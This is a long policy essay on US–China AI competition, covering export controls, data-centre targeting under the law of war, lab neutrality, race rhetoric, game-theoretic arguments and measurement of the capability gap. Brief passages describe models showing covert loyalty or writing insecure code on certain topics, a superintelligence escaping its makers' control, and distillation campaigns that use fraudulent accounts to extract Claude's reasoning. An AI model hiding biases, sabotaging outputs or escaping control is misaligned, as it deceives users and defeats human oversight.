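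The Cairo Review's essay puts the cost of the controls to Nvidia, other chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, but it shows no calculation. It adds the cost of China's retaliation, which included limits on rare earth exports.

Huang wants to sell to China partly so that the world keeps building on American technology. A government that cared only about American power could accept that reasoning, so it isn't really an argument for neutrality. If Chinese firms used the chips mainly to train better models and still moved to Huawei when they could, the argument would fail, because the sales would not have kept those firms on American technology.

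Selling access to a model is less risky than selling chips, because a lab can watch for misuse of an online model and close the account, while a chip in Shanghai works for years whatever its owner does with it. But even if a lab offers access to every country, a government can refuse it on its citizens' behalf. Beijing blocks ChatGPT and requires public AI services to follow its content rules, so a lab would need its permission to serve users in China. Google faced similar rules there, and in 2010 it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong.

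### Data centres as military targets

The law of war gives companies another reason to stay out of conflicts. It protects civilians and civilian property from attack, which normally includes a technology company's staff and servers. A building loses this protection if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, this depends on how an army uses or will use the building, not on whether the owner has a military contract. A data centre running an army's targeting software during a war is therefore a lawful target, even though one that the same company runs for online shops is still protected.

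Many data centres serve both military and civilian customers. Under the prevailing view, military use of one part can make the whole building a lawful target. An attacker must still avoid excessive civilian harm, but the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the law of war, thinks attackers must count it. Under either view, a lawful strike on a data centre used by an army could destroy a hospital's records stored there.

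Staff are better protected than buildings, since civilians become lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) applies this rule to Palantir, whose software reportedly helped the US military identify targets in Iran. An act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Most Palantir employees, including engineers who work on its general products, do not meet these criteria, but an engineer who helps run a targeting system during a campaign might.

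*From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), by ICRC lawyers and academics, advises companies that serve a warring party to learn the law, work out how their services endanger staff and customers, and separate the equipment that armies use from the equipment that civilians use. The Record reported that the ICRC had earlier urged such companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services.

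A company can follow most of this advice without being neutral. It could support one army from servers on a military base and serve its ordinary customers from other sites. A company that sold the same targeting service to both armies would be treating them equally, but each army would have a reason to bomb it. The law of war is therefore an argument for staying out of the fighting, or at least for keeping military work separate, but not for serving all countries on equal terms.

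The 2026 war on Iran suggests that staying out of a conflict may not be enough to protect a company from it. On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage. Customers in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

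Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using these sites. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish that role before striking. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew of any military use. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and send a message to supporters of the US military.

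On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). A week later the Guards threatened OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi by name, The Next Web reported in *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

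Neutrality can protect a company only if an attacker can recognise it and chooses to respect it. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients, and they move work between sites, so an attacker can rarely tell which buildings an army is using. Iran might well have bombed a lab with an American name and a site in Dubai, even if the lab had refused all military work.

### Crypto AG and the need for proof

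Customers have good reason to doubt a company that merely says it is neutral. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, and its Swiss address was part of the appeal. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

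Crypto AG offered its machines to almost everyone, but it secretly made secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. Most of its employees did not know. In 1977 it fired an engineer who had apparently repaired Syria's machines, after American codebreakers complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months over the rigging, which the company had hidden from him.

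Hidden loyalties in an AI model could be even harder to find, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's purposes from its weights. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, show how much work it takes to detect even a simple bias. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 kinds of prompt, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI answered more favourably about their own makers. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Even in xAI's models, the bias was only 0.15 on a scale that runs to 1, too small to notice in ordinary use.

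That study measured loyalty to a company, and it can't show whether anyone intended the bias. But researchers could test for loyalty to a state in a similar way. The security company CrowdStrike ran such a test in 2025 and found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this.

But testing would not have exposed Crypto AG's owners. A lab that wanted foreign governments to believe it was neutral would also have to disclose its owners and the states it works for, and let outsiders confirm that every customer gets the same model. Secret defence contracts would make that very difficult.

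### Whether Chinese labs could be neutral

The Cairo Review's essay goes too far in saying that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu AI, alleging that the company was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu denied this, and the US government is hardly impartial, but the essay offers too little evidence to support its claim about every leading lab.

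What Beijing could demand of Chinese labs matters more than what they do now. Chinese law already requires them to cooperate with state intelligence work, and the state also limits who and what can leave the country. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In 2020, China restricted exports of recommendation algorithms while Washington was pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app. In January 2026, China began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

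A Chinese lab therefore can't credibly promise independence, but it can provide equal access by publishing its model weights, because Beijing can't delete a copy stored on a server in Nairobi. The model may still reflect the state's views. R1, for example, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer them and published the new version in February 2025.

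A foreign buyer can reasonably trust a Chinese model running on the buyer's own machines more than the same lab's online service, which Beijing could monitor or shut down. The supplier of a closed American model can fight its government in court, but if it loses, the buyer has no copy of the model to fall back on.

### Selling to repressive states

The most serious objection to neutrality is that equal treatment can have very unequal effects. Suppose a lab sells the same tool for searching private messages, at the same price and under the same contract, to the police in Oslo and in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The Oslo police use it to find burglars, while the Urumqi police use it to find people they think pray too often. A lab that ignores this difference is helping to repress people, even if it treats all governments equally.

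Supporters of neutrality can answer that equal terms can still be strict. A lab could sell to every country and forbid every customer, including its own government, to track whole populations or draw up lists of dissidents. Microsoft enforced such a rule against an American ally in the autumn of 2025, when it cut off cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians by anyone, so it did not need a special policy on Israel.

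But Microsoft acted only after The Guardian exposed the project. Even if a lab watched its customers more closely, a security ministry could divide its work into requests that look harmless, such as translating messages, sorting a table of addresses and repairing a database. It could also download an open model and ignore the lab's terms. Rules on conduct are much better at stopping large projects that somebody is likely to notice than at stopping a careful ministry with competent programmers.

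With such rules, neutrality comes fairly close to Amodei's coalition, except that the coalition would judge a country's conduct before giving it access, while equal terms would give it access until somebody showed that it had broken the rules. That is much better for the village doctor, but the lab will often discover repression only after its model has contributed to it.

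## The case for rejecting the race

A company can want to sell to everyone and still talk about AI as a contest between nations. Nvidia argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world, Transformer reports. People who reject the race think such talk is itself dangerous, because it makes governments hurry and distrust any agreement. They want labs to stop talking this way and to use their influence to push for limits that the United States and China would both accept.

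A lab that took this advice would stop citing China as a reason to oppose safety rules. It would correct officials who exaggerated what Chinese developers were doing, and it would say publicly what it would give up if its rivals did the same. It could still choose its customers, for example by refusing to sell to the Chinese army, without promising Washington a victory over China.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made the case early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a few months after China published its 2017 AI plan. They considered the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of an actual race, and warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. They also asked how AI researchers should respond, and whether people could describe the technology in ways that encouraged collaboration.

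### The security dilemma

Suppose two neighbouring states, Norland and Sudland, distrust each other, but neither wants a war. Norland trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power stations, so that its engineers can fix them. Sudland's power stations run the same software. Its generals know that Norland has the model but not what Norland plans to do with it, so they order one of their own. To have it by winter, they cut its safety testing from six months to two. Norland's generals now see a hostile neighbour rushing to build something that could shut down their power stations, and they cut their own testing too.

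A year later, each state faces a rival that can black out its cities, and each relies on a model that nobody has tested properly. Both were safer at the start, although every step looked sensible to the people who took it. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds in a way that leaves both less safe.

AI makes the dilemma worse because its power is hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they can only estimate what its models can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

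The example depends on both states mainly wanting to be safe. If Sudland had always meant to conquer Norland, Norland's restraint would only have made the conquest easier. Much of the case for rejecting the race therefore depends on what China wants.

### Why Beijing is listening too

Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that a lab's warning to Washington that the winner of the race will take everything could come true because Beijing can read it too. If Chinese leaders believed that the loser faced permanent subjugation, they would have to catch up by any means or stop everyone else, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. American officials would treat either response as proof that the race was real. Werner agrees with the labs that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but thinks their way of saying so makes the danger worse.

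*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that Amodei's entente essay gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security, because it calls for "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991".

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Ó hÉigeartaigh considers this fiction dangerous partly because it could become true if enough people act on it.

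Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts are listening to American talk of a race. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. According to the publication Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how talk of a race would do harm.

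Werner's evidence of Chinese retaliation is harder to interpret. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But it did so after the United States had restricted its access to the best chips, and those restrictions could explain its response without any influence from essays about superintelligence.

The critics' timeline also weakens their case. They trace American race talk back to 2017 and say China is still not racing for the most advanced AI. If both claims are true, years of race talk have failed to produce the race they fear. Their best answer is that the talk hasn't convinced Chinese leaders yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the government's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Better models could change their minds, and then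 the labs' claims about what the winner gets would matter much more.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind this kind of proposal and argue that, under them, racing is a terrible idea. They suppose that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage even over a nuclear power. They also suppose that governments know this and care most about survival.

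An American project to build superintelligence could lead to war before it was finished. If China expected the superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or expected to win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have no rival to race. The project would need too much power, equipment and staff to stay hidden. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that American labs would have no time to spare for safety.

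Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the model, the American lead would disappear. If they could not, Beijing would have a stronger reason to attack.

Suppose the United States finished the project anyway. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat the American one if its makers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it more likely. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for any other country to keep up, which would also leave safety researchers very little time. If the makers did keep control, they would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts as over China, a danger Amodei also recognises.

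Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine. With these numbers, an agreement would be worth keeping even if inspectors could miss many violations.

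This result depends almost entirely on valuing a lone win at 2 points. A government that valued it at 9 would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. A government that valued it at 12 would race even if it knew that its rival would hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. An official who trusts American engineers to control superintelligence, and American courts to control the engineers, will probably value a lone win at more than 10.

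Even a government that cares only about survival might race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. Racing is then the safer choice. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, which would be hard but not impossible for inspectors to achieve.

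Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. But companies also use their largest data centres to train ordinary commercial models, and satellite images don't show which kind of model is being trained. Katzke and Futerman admit that better methods could reduce the scale of training and make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement based on counting large data centres might work for only a limited time.

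Rendall and colleagues are also less sure that a race would lead to a preventive war. Most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But governments that don't take superintelligence seriously are also unlikely to negotiate limits on it, and companies could then go on competing to build it for commercial reasons.

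*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong argument against seeking permanent American dominance, but a much weaker one against seeking a year's lead to repair software and negotiate. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

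### How companies brought the race to Washington

Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

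Other companies used the race to ask for government money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

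By 2024, opponents of AI regulation routinely cited the race with China, as they did in the campaign against California's SB 1047. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China get ahead. OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that it said would help China.

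The campaigns had mixed results. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky each use was. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to keep the country from losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Companies used the race argument repeatedly, but it is unclear from this history how many votes it changed.

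Companies also used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that America would win, and Nvidia wanted looser ones for the same reason. An official who accepts that America must win still can't decide from that alone whether to allow a chip sale.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls, and has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises both, so these connections give little reason to suspect it of exaggeration. The companies' statements are also on the public record.

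### Whether dropping the rules makes anyone safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests the argument that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three things are true: an AI lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and moving faster improves security more than dropping the rules harms it.

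He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and he sees no sense in permanently giving up safety for a lead that disappears within months. Companies report that good rules speed up their work by making clear what they must do. Weak rules also create dangers at home. A government that stops requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, for example, helps anyone who wants to build a biological weapon and does not slow China down.

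The claim that rules do little to hold labs back is the weakest of these arguments. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, which Abiri credits with helping to create Tesla and BYD. A carmaker can sell a cleaner car, but a lab that spends six months testing a model may have nothing extra to sell. Some rules will slow labs down, and supporters should argue that the safety is worth the delay.

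Abiri's argument is a stronger objection to OpenAI's 2025 lobbying than to Anthropic's strategy, since Amodei wants both a lead over China and regulation. But a lab can't control how others use its warnings. When Anthropic tells Congress that losing to China would be a disaster, a company that opposes safety testing can quote that warning.

### Whether one lab's silence would matter

Critics of the race generally accept that the United States and China were rivals over trade and Taiwan long before any lab mentioned superintelligence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that race rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious goals. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real but questions whether it has a finish line that gives the first to cross it a permanent advantage. Two countries can compete for decades without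 having to treat the next year as their last chance to win.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that supporters of racing often reply that China would race whatever America did. Herman, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, observed that China kept moving towards its AI goals while activists in America were calling for a moratorium. That is true, but American labs kept going too, so nobody has found out what China would do if the United States stopped.

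One lab would also probably achieve little by keeping quiet. If Anthropic never mentioned China again, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz would still promote the idea of a race. So would the president, who insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. The Trump administration no longer needs a lab to supply the idea. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, it often uses the race to explain its push for more energy production and less AI regulation.

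Labs know things that politicians don't. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated foreign threats. If a leading lab told Congress that its own tests showed no sign of a decisive advantage, officials would find that harder to dismiss than the same statement from a professor. The lab might lose some government contracts as a result.

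A lab that condemns the race but keeps releasing stronger models would do little to reassure Beijing, because it would still appear to Chinese planners to be racing. A believable version of this position would therefore include an offer to slow down on stated conditions and a way for outsiders to check that the lab had done so.

### What would show whether China is racing

China's government said in 2017 that it wants to lead in AI, but it is less clear whether it is trying to be the first to build AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention either and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require.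 The Chinese AI company Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They noted that neither China nor the United States had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the US decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China hardly looked like racing either.

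CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, disagrees about Chinese aims and finds that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI and wide adoption at the same time. China supports brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, as well as large language models. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied approach is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI. If they are right, a programme to put robots in factories could also be an AGI programme, and anyone looking only for giant data centres would miss it.

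The evidence that China is not racing also comes from fewer independent sources than it first appears. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the Wire China article and the research behind Transformer's history, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. He may well be right, but the three publications should not count as separate confirmations.

Official plans can't settle whether China is racing, because they would leave out a secret project. How China uses its chips, money and people would be better evidence. Beijing would look much more like a racer if it took chips from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance for a single project, set a deadline and classified the research. It would also be a bad sign if leading Chinese labs stopped publishing their models' weights just as they caught up with American labs. Publishing them now is weaker evidence, because a lab that is behind can attract users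 by giving its models away.

Low spending is ambiguous too, because China may be holding back only for lack of chips. The H200 sales could help show whether it is. If Chinese companies obtain large numbers of these chips, the hawks' account will look better if most are used to train a few enormous models, and the critics' account will look better if most are used to run services for shops, hospitals and factories.

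An offer of mutual inspection would test Chinese aims more directly. If Beijing let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, it would be hard to argue that China was secretly racing there. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because even a government with no plan to race might not want inspectors to learn too much about its other defences. Katzke and Futerman cite research which finds that this problem is the main reason arms control is rare.

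## How large the US lead is, and what could erode it

Chinese companies' best models are four to nine months behind the best American ones, according to most estimates from 2026. Labs that want to help democracies stay ahead need that gap to last, or to grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. They also need the gap to give democracies a useful advantage, which is much harder to show.

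### Measuring the gap

A lead in months is the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it from an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model then available and finds how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or worse, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

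A lead measured in months shrinks when the frontier moves faster, even if the difference in ability stays the same. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, had been only four months behind closed models on average since January. But the average gap was 8 points on the index, which would take about seven months to cover at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. So the four-month figure may reflect faster improvement in American models rather than Chinese labs coming any closer in ability.

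In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI uses the test results to estimate both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. A model's odds of solving a task depend on the gap between the two, and 400 extra points of ability on CAISI's published scale multiply those odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

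DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three public sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Labs can prepare for public tests, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that labs across the industry, not just Chinese ones, routinely buy training data for the tests where their models are behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

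Later tests showed slightly smaller gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model from February, four months earlier.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. Chris McGuire, speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, read the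 assessment as putting Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking.

Official tests are too rare to track the gap month by month. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Why some measures show almost no lead

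The lead looks tiny on other measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October 2026, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure comes from comparing scores on LiveBench, a set of tests on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Futurism reported that Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% gap in March on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

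These percentages are consistent with a lead of six or eight months. Two students can score 96% and 99% on an easy exam even if the weaker one needs another year of study to catch up. Abiri's argument that an AI lead disappears within months is weaker than it looks because it rests on percentages of this kind.

Rankings can mislead too, because a new Chinese model tends to rank highest when it is released. Kimi K3 ranked third in July on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis but had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November the leading Chinese model scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that somewhat disadvantaged Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions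 are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reported those scores, suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

All of these comparisons use public release dates, so they probably understate the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues in a December 2026 analysis that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The analysis adds two months to account for this, which would raise Epoch's figure from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, and the correction would shrink if Chinese labs also began holding models back.

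### What computing power is worth in months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the lead from chips instead of test scores. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* calls for the United States to extend its lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP finds that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI ability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observed.

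The same figures give a rough idea of what the United States would lose by slowing down. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, one doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If American labs gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall to eightfold and the lead before distillation to 9.75 months. The lead after distillation depends on whether copying recovers half of any gap or a fixed 6.5 months:

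| Computing power given up by US labs | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead before distillation | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that Chinese labs get no more chips and that labs on both sides keep dividing their chips between research and customers as they do now. It shows where the lead would eventually settle. The change would not be immediate, because an American lab that lost half its chips would still have the models and methods it had already developed. The value of a doubling is also uncertain. Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year, combined with a yearly doubling of computing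 power, would make each doubling worth four months.

By this kind of calculation, small sacrifices barely affect the US lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a guess that safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power by 1–2%. At one doubling every 3.25 months, a 2% loss would set American labs back about three days.

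ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about larger sacrifices, predicting that limits on American labs' computing power or their use of AI to automate research would lose the US a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. As in the table, the reasoning is that each step up in ability takes several times more computing power, so a lab can lose a lot of it and fall back only a little. The table supports this for a cut of half, but for a cut of three quarters the result depends on how copying works, which nobody knows. Chip counts also can't show how much restricting automated research would reduce the lead. If models soon do most of the work of designing their successors, a country that kept them out of that work could lose its lead much faster than the table suggests.

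ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying releases. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and holds it until July to test it. A Chinese lab that trains on the model's answers also has to wait until July, so the American lab loses little of its true lead. It might even gain, since Chinese labs would have older models to learn from. But this argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying. A Chinese lab that improved through its own research would lose nothing from the delay, and for six months it would face weaker competition for customers. ChinaTalk replies that the revenue American labs gave up would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

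If this is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without first reaching an agreement with China, which would undercut the claim that any American caution gives China the lead. But officials may not feel safe slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without a definite threshold, the government can always decide it needs a larger lead before it slows down.

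### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

If IFP is right, copying cuts the American lead in half, so it matters a good deal how much of it goes on. Almost all the detailed numbers come from Anthropic:

- In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of them, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026).
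- In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.
- In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through some 3,500 accounts, and more than 12 million in 14 days to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

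The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. Anthropic linked the 3,500 accounts to one another because they all used the same fixed prompt, designed to extract Claude's reasoning. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic said, people who thought they were talking to Kimi got Claude's answers.

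Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but it isn't the only accuser. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI and Google had also reported such attacks. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and said they had been systematically mining American models since 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

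Whether distillation is wrong is a separate dispute. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique and the American campaign against it political. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate when a lab uses it on its own models. According to Toner, the American companies object that the Chinese firms breached a contract by training competing models, which violates the companies' terms of service.

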